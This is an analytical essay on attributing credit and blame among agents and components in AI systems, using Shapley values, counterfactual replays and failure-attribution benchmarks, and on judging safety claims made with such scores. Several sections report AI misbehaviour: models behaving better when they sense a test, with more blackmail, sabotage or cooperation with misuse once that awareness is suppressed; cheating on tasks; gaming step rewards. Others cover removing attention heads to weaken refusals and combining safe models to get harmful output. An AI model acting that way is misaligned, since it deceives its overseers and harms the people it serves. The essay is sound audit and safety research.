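All four rules give the agent the same average update. In general, if agents choose independently and absent ones follow their current policies, an agent's marginal contribution in any ordering, averaged over its teammates' actions, equals its first-in advantage, so the ordering affects only the noise. Placing agent 1 first removes the noise here because it averages out agent 2's action completely, but this requires exact Q-values. A learned critic makes errors that may differ between rules, so the ranking in the last column may not hold in practice.

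The update can be correct on average without completeness, as with COMA, whose credits sum to 1 when the advantage is 3/4. But if the agents' owners are dividing a prize of 1 fairly, the credits must sum to 1, and the owners need a reason for the ordering they use or for averaging over orderings. Noise matters less to them because they are dividing one known result.

A fair share of the reward may also fail to motivate an agent to help its team. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent can either earn 0.35 by answering its own question or pay a fee to uncover a danger facing its partner. In one version, uncovering the danger secures a team prize worth 1 in total. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 by helping, so an equal share of 0.5 is enough to make helping worthwhile. With a fee of 0.20, the agent needs at least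 0.55, so an equal share is too small, even though helping still benefits the team.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation. It always helped when its share was just large enough for a net gain and never helped when the share was just too small. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own payoff.

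## Tracing a result through a workflow of agents

After a team of agents finishes a task, its owner may want to know which agent was responsible for the result. Training can average over thousands of episodes, but an explanation concerns a single episode, in which the agents acted in one actual order. That order may have changed both the result and how an analyst would divide credit for it.

### When one agent has to act first

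Suppose agent 1 gathers sources for a report and agent 2 writes it. The report earns 1 if agent 1 acts before agent 2, and 0 otherwise. The value function has to account for the order, as it did for the two players who earned 3 or 8 depending on who joined first.

Nowak and Radzik introduced games in *generalized characteristic function form* in 1994, in which a group's value can depend on the order of its members. For example, if two agents succeed only when agent 1 acts before agent 2, then v(1) = 0, v(2) = 0, v(1, 2) = 1 and v(2, 1) = 0. Including order means evaluating many more groups, since five agents form 326 ordered groups but only 32 sets.

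Michalak and colleagues compare two extensions of the Shapley value to such games. The *Nowak-Radzik value*, the average used for those two players, always adds a new player at the end of the group. Agent 1 adds 0 in either position, so it gets 0. Agent 2 adds 0 when it acts first and 1 when it acts second, so it gets 1/2.

The *Sánchez-Bergantiños value*, from 1997, averages the results of inserting the new player at every possible position in the existing group. If one agent is already there, the other can go before or after it, and only one of these positions produces a successful report. Each agent therefore adds 1/2 when it joins second and 0 when it joins first, which averages to a credit of 1/4.

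| Rule | Credit to agent 1 | Credit to agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak-Radzik | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sánchez-Bergantiños | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value, order fixed as 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley value, order fixed as 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rules differ in what they count as a null player. Under Nowak and Radzik's axiom, a player gets nothing if adding it at the end never changes the value. Agent 1 therefore gets nothing, although agent 2 could not have succeeded without it. Under the other axiom, a player gets nothing only if inserting it at any position never changes the value, so agent 1 keeps a share.

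Both rules divide the average result, 1/2, although the successful report earned 1. To explain one finished run, an analyst can keep the actual order and measure the result of every smaller group in that order. The measurements then form an ordinary AND system, whose credits sum to 1.

But two agents that would succeed in either order would get the same credits. The ordinary Shapley calculation doesn't record that reversing the agents would have ruined the report, so the analyst has to state that separately. The Sánchez-Bergantiños value also loses this information, because it equals the Shapley value of a game in which each set of agents is worth its average over orders. It would also give 1/4 each to two agents that succeed half the time in either order.

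### The effect of one changed action

Another way to explain an episode is to ask how it would have ended if an agent had acted differently at one step. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the effect of that change between the agents and their environment.

An episode can be modeled as a chain of states and actions, each of which depends on earlier events and a random term. Given a recorded episode, one can infer which random terms could have produced it, then change one action and replay the episode with those terms. The *total counterfactual effect* of that change is the expected outcome of the replays minus the recorded outcome.

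The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. The treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation. The total effect of that change is therefore 0.82.

The new treatment changes the patient's condition directly, and also indirectly by changing what the AI and the clinician do afterwards. We can separate these two effects by comparing four versions of the episode.

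| Action at step 10 | Later actions | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As recorded | v(none) |
| Original | As they would be after the change | v(agents) |
| Changed | As recorded | v(state) |
| Changed | As they would be after the change | v(both) |

The part that passes through the agents is v(agents) − v(none). It might seem natural to measure the environment's part as v(state) − v(none), but then both parts are first-in effects and usually don't sum to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead measure the environment's part in reverse. They start with everything changed and put the original action back, while the later actions stay as they would be after the change. This *reverse state-specific effect* is v(agents) − v(both), and

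v(both) − v(none) = [v(agents) − v(none)] − [v(agents) − v(both)].

The middle value cancels, as in Pearl's formula for direct and indirect effects.

Suppose the new treatment alone raises the chance of success from 0 to 0.1, the new follow-up alone raises it to 0.3, and together they raise it to 0.9. The two first-in effects sum to only 0.4. The reverse effect of switching back to the old treatment while keeping the new follow-up is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Subtracting this from the follow-up's first-in effect of 0.3 gives the full 0.9.

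In the sepsis case, about 0.374 of the effect passes through later actions and 0.446 through the patient's states. This split gives the whole interaction to the states. The opposite order would also be complete. In the example with made-up numbers, it would give the agents 0.8 instead of 0.3, and the state 0.1 instead of 0.6. To show how much credit would shift in the sepsis case, an analyst would also need to report v(state).

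Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values only to divide the agents' part of the effect among them. For each group of agents, they let its members respond to the change while the others repeat their recorded actions. The AI and the clinician act repeatedly, so neither comes entirely before the other. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, the two agents' separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. Shapley values remove this gap by construction.

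The states have a natural order, so the method goes through them chronologically instead of averaging over orderings. It measures how much each state, together with the actions taken there, reduces the remaining uncertainty about the effect, and gives each state a share proportional to that reduction. In the sepsis example, knowing the patient's counterfactual state at step 13 would remove nearly all the uncertainty. The shares measure information, though, and in a fully deterministic environment there is no uncertainty to divide.

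The split could matter for blame. A clinician might foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will respond to the change. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action. The other 26.5%, about 0.22 of the 0.82, passes through the AI.

The method can also give no credit to an agent that acts only through others. In a second experiment, a language model gave instructions to two agents that moved objects around a grid. When the researchers forced one agent to pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions. All the credit went to the agent that followed the new instructions, and the language model got none because it could not affect the grid directly. A manager in a workflow of language models could go uncredited for the same reason.

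All these numbers depend on the causal model, which records alone may not identify, as with the agent that had two buttons. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among the possible models by making an assumption about the random terms, and they acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice.

### Reading contributions from a transcript

Most workflows of language models have no such causal model, and rerunning them for every group of agents is expensive. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate contributions from one transcript instead:

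1. List the points in a scoring rubric that the output earned, with their weights.
2. Have a language model trace each point back through the transcript to the statements that support it, and note which agent made each connection.
3. Find the smallest groups of agents whose connections are enough to support the point.
4. Compute the Möbius coefficients of the resulting rule and divide each equally among the members of its group.

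In a medical example, a correct diagnosis is worth 10. Agent A extracts the symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from them. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the patient's record. The rule for a correct diagnosis is therefore "A and B, or C", with coefficients of 1 for A and B together, 1 for C alone and −1 for all three. A correct prescription is worth 20 and needs A, B and D.

| Agent | Diagnosis | Prescription | Total |
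|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

Jiang and colleagues prove that these credits equal the ordinary Shapley values if the value depends only on which agents take part, the transcript reveals all the relevant support, no agent's text masks another's, and the order doesn't matter. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the team that has to gather sources before writing. A transcript of that team's successful run would show agent 2 using agent 1's sources, and each would get 1/2, but the transcript wouldn't show that the reverse order fails.

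The rules also contain only "and" and "or", so adding an agent can never remove support for a point. They therefore cannot represent an agent that overwrites a correct answer, or a pair of agents that works like XOR.

To test the theorem, Jiang and colleagues used 50 medical questions and three agents that worked independently on separate parts of each answer. They compared several methods with exact Shapley values, which required scoring all seven nonempty groups of agents. The table gives each method's Kendall rank correlation with the exact values.

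| Method | Kendall correlation | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A language model estimates the shares directly | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Semantic Cooperative Games | 0.814 | 13.7 |

With three agents, the method used 85.7% fewer calls than the exact calculation. With four, it used 93.3% fewer, but the correlation fell to 0.665. Since the researchers designed the three-agent workflow to meet the theorem's conditions, its correlation fell short of 1 because of misread transcripts and inconsistent scoring, not order. In one case, two agents both identified a skin infection, but the method credited only one of them because it missed the OR relationship between them.

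Jiang and colleagues also checked individual connections by removing the supporting statements and rerunning the agent that had used them. The reruns confirmed 149 of 160 connections but did not measure how many the method had missed.

A second experiment compared the credits with the damage from inserting errors into each agent's work. Across four workflows, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.87 for medium and strong errors and 0.61 for weak ones. The two measures did not agree in two other workflows. In one, specialists did the substantive work and a final agent merged and formatted it. The final agent got very little credit, yet corrupting its work sharply reduced the score. In the other, a chain of five agents, corrupting almost any agent's work did serious damage.

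Credit and damage differ here partly because they have different baselines. Credit compares an agent's contribution with no contribution, while the attack replaces it with a harmful one, so a formatter that adds little to an answer can still ruin it.

### The decisive error

When a run fails, developers usually want one step to repair. Benchmarks for *failure attribution* test whether a model can tell from the log of a failed run which agent and which step caused the failure. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 such logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a *decisive error* is a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest. *DCFA* (2026) argues for focusing on decisive errors because they are the most useful place to intervene.

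The best method in the original Who&When tests identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. *AgenTracer* later trained a small model that beat large commercial models on the benchmark by up to 18.18%. Results on Who&When Pro, a larger successor, are much better, at least for single agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs out of its tests because attribution on them was already nearly saturated.

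*Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Its developers replayed a successful run up to a chosen step and then injected an error. They kept only the errors that made the run fail, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the labels more reliable, but it also means that every run would have succeeded without the injected error. High accuracy on these runs may not carry over to failures with several independent causes.

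*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that Who&When logs often contain several errors, and that the labelled one may not be the most important. In one log, the label is on step 4, where an agent retrieved a page of search results without extracting the information it needed. That was still a plausible intermediate step, and the paper describes the agent's lack of progress at steps 11 and 15 as more serious. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) found that the labels also tend to fall early in the runs. A method could therefore gain accuracy on this benchmark just by favouring early steps.

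### Two errors, each sufficient

Suppose one agent copies a wrong figure at step 3 and another uses a wrong formula at step 7. Let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when only the errors in S are present, and 0 otherwise. Correcting one error while leaving the other in place measures the corrected error's last-in effect.

If either error alone is enough to cause failure, the two form an OR system. Correcting step 3 leaves the wrong formula, and correcting step 7 leaves the wrong figure, so neither step is decisive. If the run fails only when both errors occur, correcting either one prevents the failure, so both steps are decisive and the benchmark's convention is to label step 3.

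*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, instead labels the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. The table assumes that no other step repairs an error and that correcting step 3 does not prevent the error at step 7.

| Cause of the failure | Earliest step whose correction prevents it | Earliest step that makes it certain | Shapley value of each error |
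|---|---|---|---|
| Either error is enough | None | 3 | 1/2 |
| Both errors are needed | 3 | 7 | 1/2 |

The two definitions disagree in both rows, so accuracy on one benchmark may not predict accuracy on the other.

If the later steps run again after a correction, the second error may not recur. Suppose the agent at step 7 uses the wrong formula in 90% of reruns. Correcting step 3 then gives the right result in 10% of reruns, while correcting only step 7 never does, because the wrong figure from step 3 remains. Whether step 3 counts as decisive depends on how many reruns must succeed, which a yes-or-no definition does not specify.

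Attribution methods also differ in how they choose among several candidate causes. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) instructs a language model to prefer the earliest of several similar candidates, while *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each candidate explains the failure. Readers can't see this choice when the result is a single label. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels the steps that contributed to the failure in 88 failed runs, rather than only the first decisive step. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, keeps a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label when it cannot isolate the cause.

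When a developer suspects two errors, comparing four versions of the run is more informative than a label: the original, one with only the first error corrected, one with only the second corrected, and one with both corrected. If only the last version succeeds, either error alone was enough to make the run fail, and the developer has to fix both.

### Running the counterfactual

Many methods never run these versions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that researchers define causes by what a correction would change, but often ask a language model to guess that change from the log. They say researchers should use reruns, or an estimator validated against reruns, to support any claim that something in an agent's history caused a failure.

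*DoVer* (2025) tests its diagnoses by changing the messages of the agent that coordinates the others, then resuming the run. This rescued 18% to 28% of failed runs on tasks from two benchmarks for general assistants, and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. A rescue shows that the new message was enough to avoid the failure, but the old message may not have been the only cause, because good advice can also help an agent work around a different error.

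Editing a log may also leave the environment damaged. If an agent deletes a file and a developer removes only the message about it, the rerun tests the effect of the message but not of the deletion. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% when the researchers restored a correct repository before each bug, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. To measure the whole effect of an error, a developer therefore has to restart from before it happened or repair both the log and the environment.

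Even a saved copy of the environment may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Restored copies of a state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 at a 20% failure rate. The saved copies did not include the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference.

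The final scores were all the same, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change a language model's behaviour. They recommend checking restored runs against an unedited original before attributing any difference to a correction.

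## Judging a safety claim built on credit scores

Developers and auditors sometimes use credit scores to argue that a system is safe. They may report that a component contributes almost nothing to harmful outputs, or that disabling the highest-scoring components would prevent such outputs. Each claim is a prediction about how the system would behave after a particular change. A reviewer should therefore identify that change and check whether anyone has tested it.

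| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Removing this part stops the behaviour | The part's last-in effect, or the effect of removing a whole group together |
| This part alone can produce the behaviour | The part's first-in effect |
| No combination of parts produces the behaviour | Every combination, or a proven limit that covers them all |
| This is a fair way to share a fixed total | The Shapley value, if the parts are interchangeable for the purpose |

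To calculate Shapley values exactly, an analyst has to run the system with every combination of parts, and those runs give the numbers needed to check the claims about behaviour. Some of those numbers may be missing if the analyst estimates the values from sampled orderings instead.

### Ten components, two of which matter

Suppose a system has ten components and produces a harmful output exactly when component A, component B or both are active. If the harmful output counts as 1, A and B each have a Shapley value of 1/2, and the other eight components have values of 0.

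An auditor who removes one component at a time will see the harmful output in all ten tests. The auditor can correctly report that no single component is necessary for it, but not that A and B are harmless, because removing both ends the behaviour. Of the 45 possible pairs, only this one has any effect when removed.

Now suppose the output appears only when A and B are both active. The Shapley values are the same as before, but removing either A or B stops the output. An auditor who activates one component at a time, with the other nine off, will not see the output in any of the ten tests.

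| Test | A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Remove A | Harmful output remains | Harmful output stops |
| Remove A and B | Harmful output stops | Harmful output stops |
| Activate A alone | Harmful output appears | No harmful output |

Removing larger groups can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. If the auditor of the first system switches off five components at random, the chance of switching off both A and B is 2/9. Ten such tests have a 92% chance of stopping the output at least once. This works best for separable parts, such as tools or agents. Disabling half of a neural network would probably ruin all of its output, not just the harmful behaviour.

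Testing every pair may not be enough either. If a third component, C, could also produce the output by itself, removing any two components would not stop the behaviour. In general, testing every group of up to k components can miss a hazard that has k + 1 independent sources.

### Refusals and groups of attention heads

Researchers have tried to find the attention heads responsible for chat models' refusals of harmful requests. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) found that one 7-billion-parameter model complied with more harmful requests as researchers removed more of its high-scoring heads together. With a different form of removal, the effect was weaker and did not grow with the number of heads. A claim about how many heads support a safeguard therefore has to include the removal method.

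According to *SafeSeek* (2026), which reviews that work, the researchers scored heads by removing them one at a time, then assembled a group with a greedy search. They concluded that safety often depends on a small subset of heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and treats this concentration as a vulnerability.

A greedy search can miss redundant components. In the system where A or B is enough, removing either one alone has no effect, so nothing leads the search to pick A. If it removed A anyway, B's effect would show up at the next step, much as the effect of the backup heads in GPT-2 did once the name movers were removed.

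*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that even removing up to 20 of the heads ranked most relevant to safety together reversed at most one refusal in each of three models, which had originally refused 39, 49 and 50 harmful requests. Other heads may have kept the refusals going, or the ranking may have picked heads that were not necessary in the first place. The removals alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. The result does not contradict the earlier findings, because the studies used different models and rankings.

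If refusals survive the loss of any one head, the safeguard may have useful backups, but if a harmful behaviour survives the loss of any one component, disabling the component with the highest score will not fix it. In both cases, the evidence covers only the groups of components that the researchers removed. A developer could report that refusals survived those removals, but not that the heads play no part in refusals or that no other change would weaken refusals.

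### Suppressing awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To measure how much its good behaviour depends on this *evaluation awareness*, a developer would have to remove the awareness and leave the rest of the model intact. Anthropic has tried to approximate this by suppressing *vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that seem to represent a concept. One way to find such a vector is to take the activations on a prompt about a test and subtract those on a prompt about a real conversation.

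The first of these experiments appears in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (September 2025). The researchers used 100 artificial scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for instance by deleting incriminating files. The model said it suspected a test in more than 80% of the scenarios and took no misaligned action in any of them. The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors, including one for "fake or suspicious content". Every suppression reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to a maximum of 8–9%, but the rate was 5% or less for most vectors and 0 for several.

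Ten random vectors of the same size produced no misaligned actions, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had this effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any suppression. The effect of suppression also varied between tests. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. Anthropic concluded that the newer model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that it had also improved in other ways.

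The company repeated the experiment on later models, with fewer vectors.

| Model | Vectors | Effect of suppression in automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 | One vector moderately increased misbehaviour, and the others had much smaller effects |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 3 | All three moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse |
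| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 3 | One vector clearly increased misbehaviour while reducing talk of a test |

Each of these results is close to a last-in effect, because the researchers suppressed a vector while the rest of the model kept working. If several vectors carry the same information, suppressing one may change little. The 8–9% figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore the largest effect of a single vector in that test, not an upper limit on how the model would behave if it had no idea it was being tested.

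The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives direct evidence that some awareness of being tested can remain. Anthropic suppressed one vector in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, then used another tool to look for signs of awareness in the model's activations. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, but its unspoken awareness remained fairly high and its blackmail rate stayed near zero. This supports the claim that the model behaves well with that vector suppressed, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a scenario it believed was real.

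Suppressing all the vectors together would disturb the model more and so do more damage to its general ability. The researchers had to limit the strength of even a single suppression to avoid incoherent output. A joint test would therefore need control vectors with the same combined strength.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that five control vectors with no connection to testing or alignment changed misbehaviour by amounts comparable to or smaller than the clearest awareness vector did. Some of the increase may therefore come from any disturbance to the model. The three measures of awareness also agreed only weakly, so there may be several kinds of awareness, or some of the measures may be unreliable. If there are several kinds, suppressing one could leave the others in place.

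The effect of suppression can also vary by type of misbehaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that suppression mainly made the model more likely to cooperate with misuse, with little change in deception or power-seeking. A single average over all types of misbehaviour would not have shown that difference.

Researchers can also do the opposite and tell a model that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from a small experiment that added one such line to a task where models often cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Running the test in all four combinations, with and without the line and with and without the suppression, would show whether the line works through the suppressed representation.

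Awareness of being tested can improve or worsen a model's behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that reasoning about being evaluated made a model less likely to act covertly. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the effect of changing test awareness on safety behaviour varies between open models. If suppressing awareness raises misbehaviour by six percentage points in half of the scenarios and lowers it by six in the rest, the average effect is zero, so a developer should report the scenarios separately.

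How often a model is aware of a test also differs from how much that awareness changes its behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness on 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. A score of 6 means an automated judge linked the awareness to a particular choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Awareness at the 43% rate could have improved that behaviour a lot, a little or not at all, and only an intervention can show which.

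### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

Developers usually test models one at a time before release. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that this can miss serious risks. Combinations of models produced several kinds of harmful material at much higher rates than either model alone. A strong model may be able to do a harmful task but refuse, while a weaker model would comply but lacks the ability. Together they form an AND system, and testing each model alone measures only its first-in effect.

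*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that the same thing can happen with agents' capabilities. Suppose one agent can read confidential files and another can send messages outside the company. Neither can leak the files alone, but together they can. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule, that having two of them gives access to the third.

A diagram that links capabilities only in pairs cannot represent this rule. In such a diagram, each capability leads to others by itself, so any route to a forbidden capability starts from a capability that one of the agents already has, and that agent could follow the route alone. An auditor who relied on pairwise links would therefore conclude that two safe agents are always safe together.

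*Runaway Reaction* (2026) studies *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that an agent can load. It proves that if a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is also safe, but not the reverse. Suppose a skill has three capabilities and an agent can use one or more of them in any order, without repeats. There are then 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 possible sequences. Two such skills used separately have 30 sequences in total, but an agent with all six capabilities has 1,956. The other 1,926 combine capabilities from both skills, so someone who vets the skills separately never sees them.

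The guarantee that every part of a safe combination is also safe assumes that adding a skill never removes a capability. Safeguards break this assumption, because a filter may make a system safe even when the model behind it gives harmful answers. The complete system then passes its test, but a reviewer most needs to examine the system without the filter.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a proof that no certificate for individual agents, however strict, can be exactly right. Suppose each agent is the left or right half of one of two keys, and a pair is dangerous only if its halves match. The left half of key 1 is safe with the right half of key 2, and the left half of key 2 is safe with the right half of key 1. A certificate that approves every safe pair must therefore approve all four halves, so it also approves the two dangerous pairs.

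A more cautious certificate could reject every right half, which would prevent the dangerous pairs but also rule out the safe ones. A monitor that sees all the agents' actions could tell safe pairs from dangerous ones, although such monitoring is difficult when the agents belong to different companies with separate safety procedures.

*Safety Cases* (2024) explains how developers could build a structured argument that an AI system is safe. Because most such arguments are easier to make for one subsystem at a time, it asks developers to estimate the risk from interactions separately. They identify harmful strategies that would be easier for a group of subsystems than for one, then estimate whether the group could carry out each strategy and would be likely to try. This directs testing towards plausible dangers, but it only covers strategies that someone has thought of.

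### When an average is good enough

One objection to all this testing is that many interactions are small, as they were in GPT-2 small when the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word. Interactions can also be sparse, and the studies that traced refusals to a few heads suggest that a short list of components may sometimes be enough. If analysts have measured small interactions on inputs like those the system will receive, an average credit can reasonably predict the effect of removing a component. Small interactions measured on very similar prompts are weaker evidence, because the interactions may grow when the prompts differ more.

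Averages are also useful for screening. In both versions of the ten-component system, Shapley values correctly pick out A and B, while single removals miss them in one version and single activations miss them in the other. A reviewer who can run only a limited number of tests could use the average to choose which components to test together.

If adding a component can never prevent the harmful output, a Shapley value of exactly zero proves that the component never matters. None of its marginal contributions can be negative, so they average zero only if all of them are zero. An estimate from sampled orderings gives a weaker guarantee. If a component contributes in at least 1% of orderings, 300 random orderings have a 95% chance of revealing it. Neither result holds if the system includes safeguards or components that work like XOR, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in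 the average, though the spread of contributions would still reveal them.

A small average is much less reassuring when an adversary can choose the combination. In a ten-part system, a component that produces harm only when it joins one particular group of five has a Shapley value of about 0.0008. That value is reasonable if the components really are added in random order, but someone who knows the right group can produce the harm every time.

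The most practical objection is that nobody can test every combination of components. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in total, and current models are far larger. Requiring a test of every combination would exclude all such safety claims, including useful ones.

Sometimes the structure of a system makes an exhaustive search unnecessary. If all of a team's outgoing messages pass through one gateway, and the gateway blocks attachments, no combination of agents can send an attachment by that route. Someone still has to verify that the gateway works and that no other route exists, but they don't have to test every group of agents. Verifiers can provide a similar guarantee for small neural networks over a chosen region of inputs. Without such a guarantee, the developer can still make a narrower claim, such as "none of the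 45 pairs we tested produced the behaviour".

Even a well-tested claim can become outdated, because fine-tuning can change a circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* found such changes even on a task where the model already had over 85% accuracy, so old scores may no longer describe a model that performs well both before and after an update. Training against a score can also make it unreliable as evidence. For example, models learned to collect summed step rewards without solving the problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

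### A short reporting standard

A report that uses credit scores to support a safety claim should state the claim, the version of the system and the following six items. The entries on the right are for the ten-component system in which either A or B is enough. The auditor has tested every component and every pair, both by removing them from the full system and by activating them with everything else off, and has sampled 50 orderings.

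| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | A removed component is switched off and not replaced |
| Ordering rule | All orderings have equal weight |
| First-in and last-in effects | 1 and 0 for A and B, and 0 and 0 for the rest |
| Spread | A standard deviation of about 0.5 for A and B, and 0 for the rest |
| Largest interactions tested | −1 for A and B, and 0 for the other 44 pairs |
| Combinations left untested | At least 662 of the 1,024 sets, all with three to seven active components |

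When there are more than a few parts, the auditor could report a Shapley residual instead of the standard deviation if there are enough runs to calculate it. For a language model, the auditor should also report how many prompts were used to measure the effects, because a model that produces no harmful outputs on 100 randomly chosen prompts could still have a true rate of harmful outputs of about 3%.

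This report supports the claim that removing A and B from the full system stops the harmful output, but not the claim that no combination of the other eight components can produce it. The auditor has not tested most of those combinations. To support the second claim, the auditor would have to test the rest of them or show that adding a component can never prevent the harmful output. If the auditor showed the latter, the single run with all eight active would be enough.
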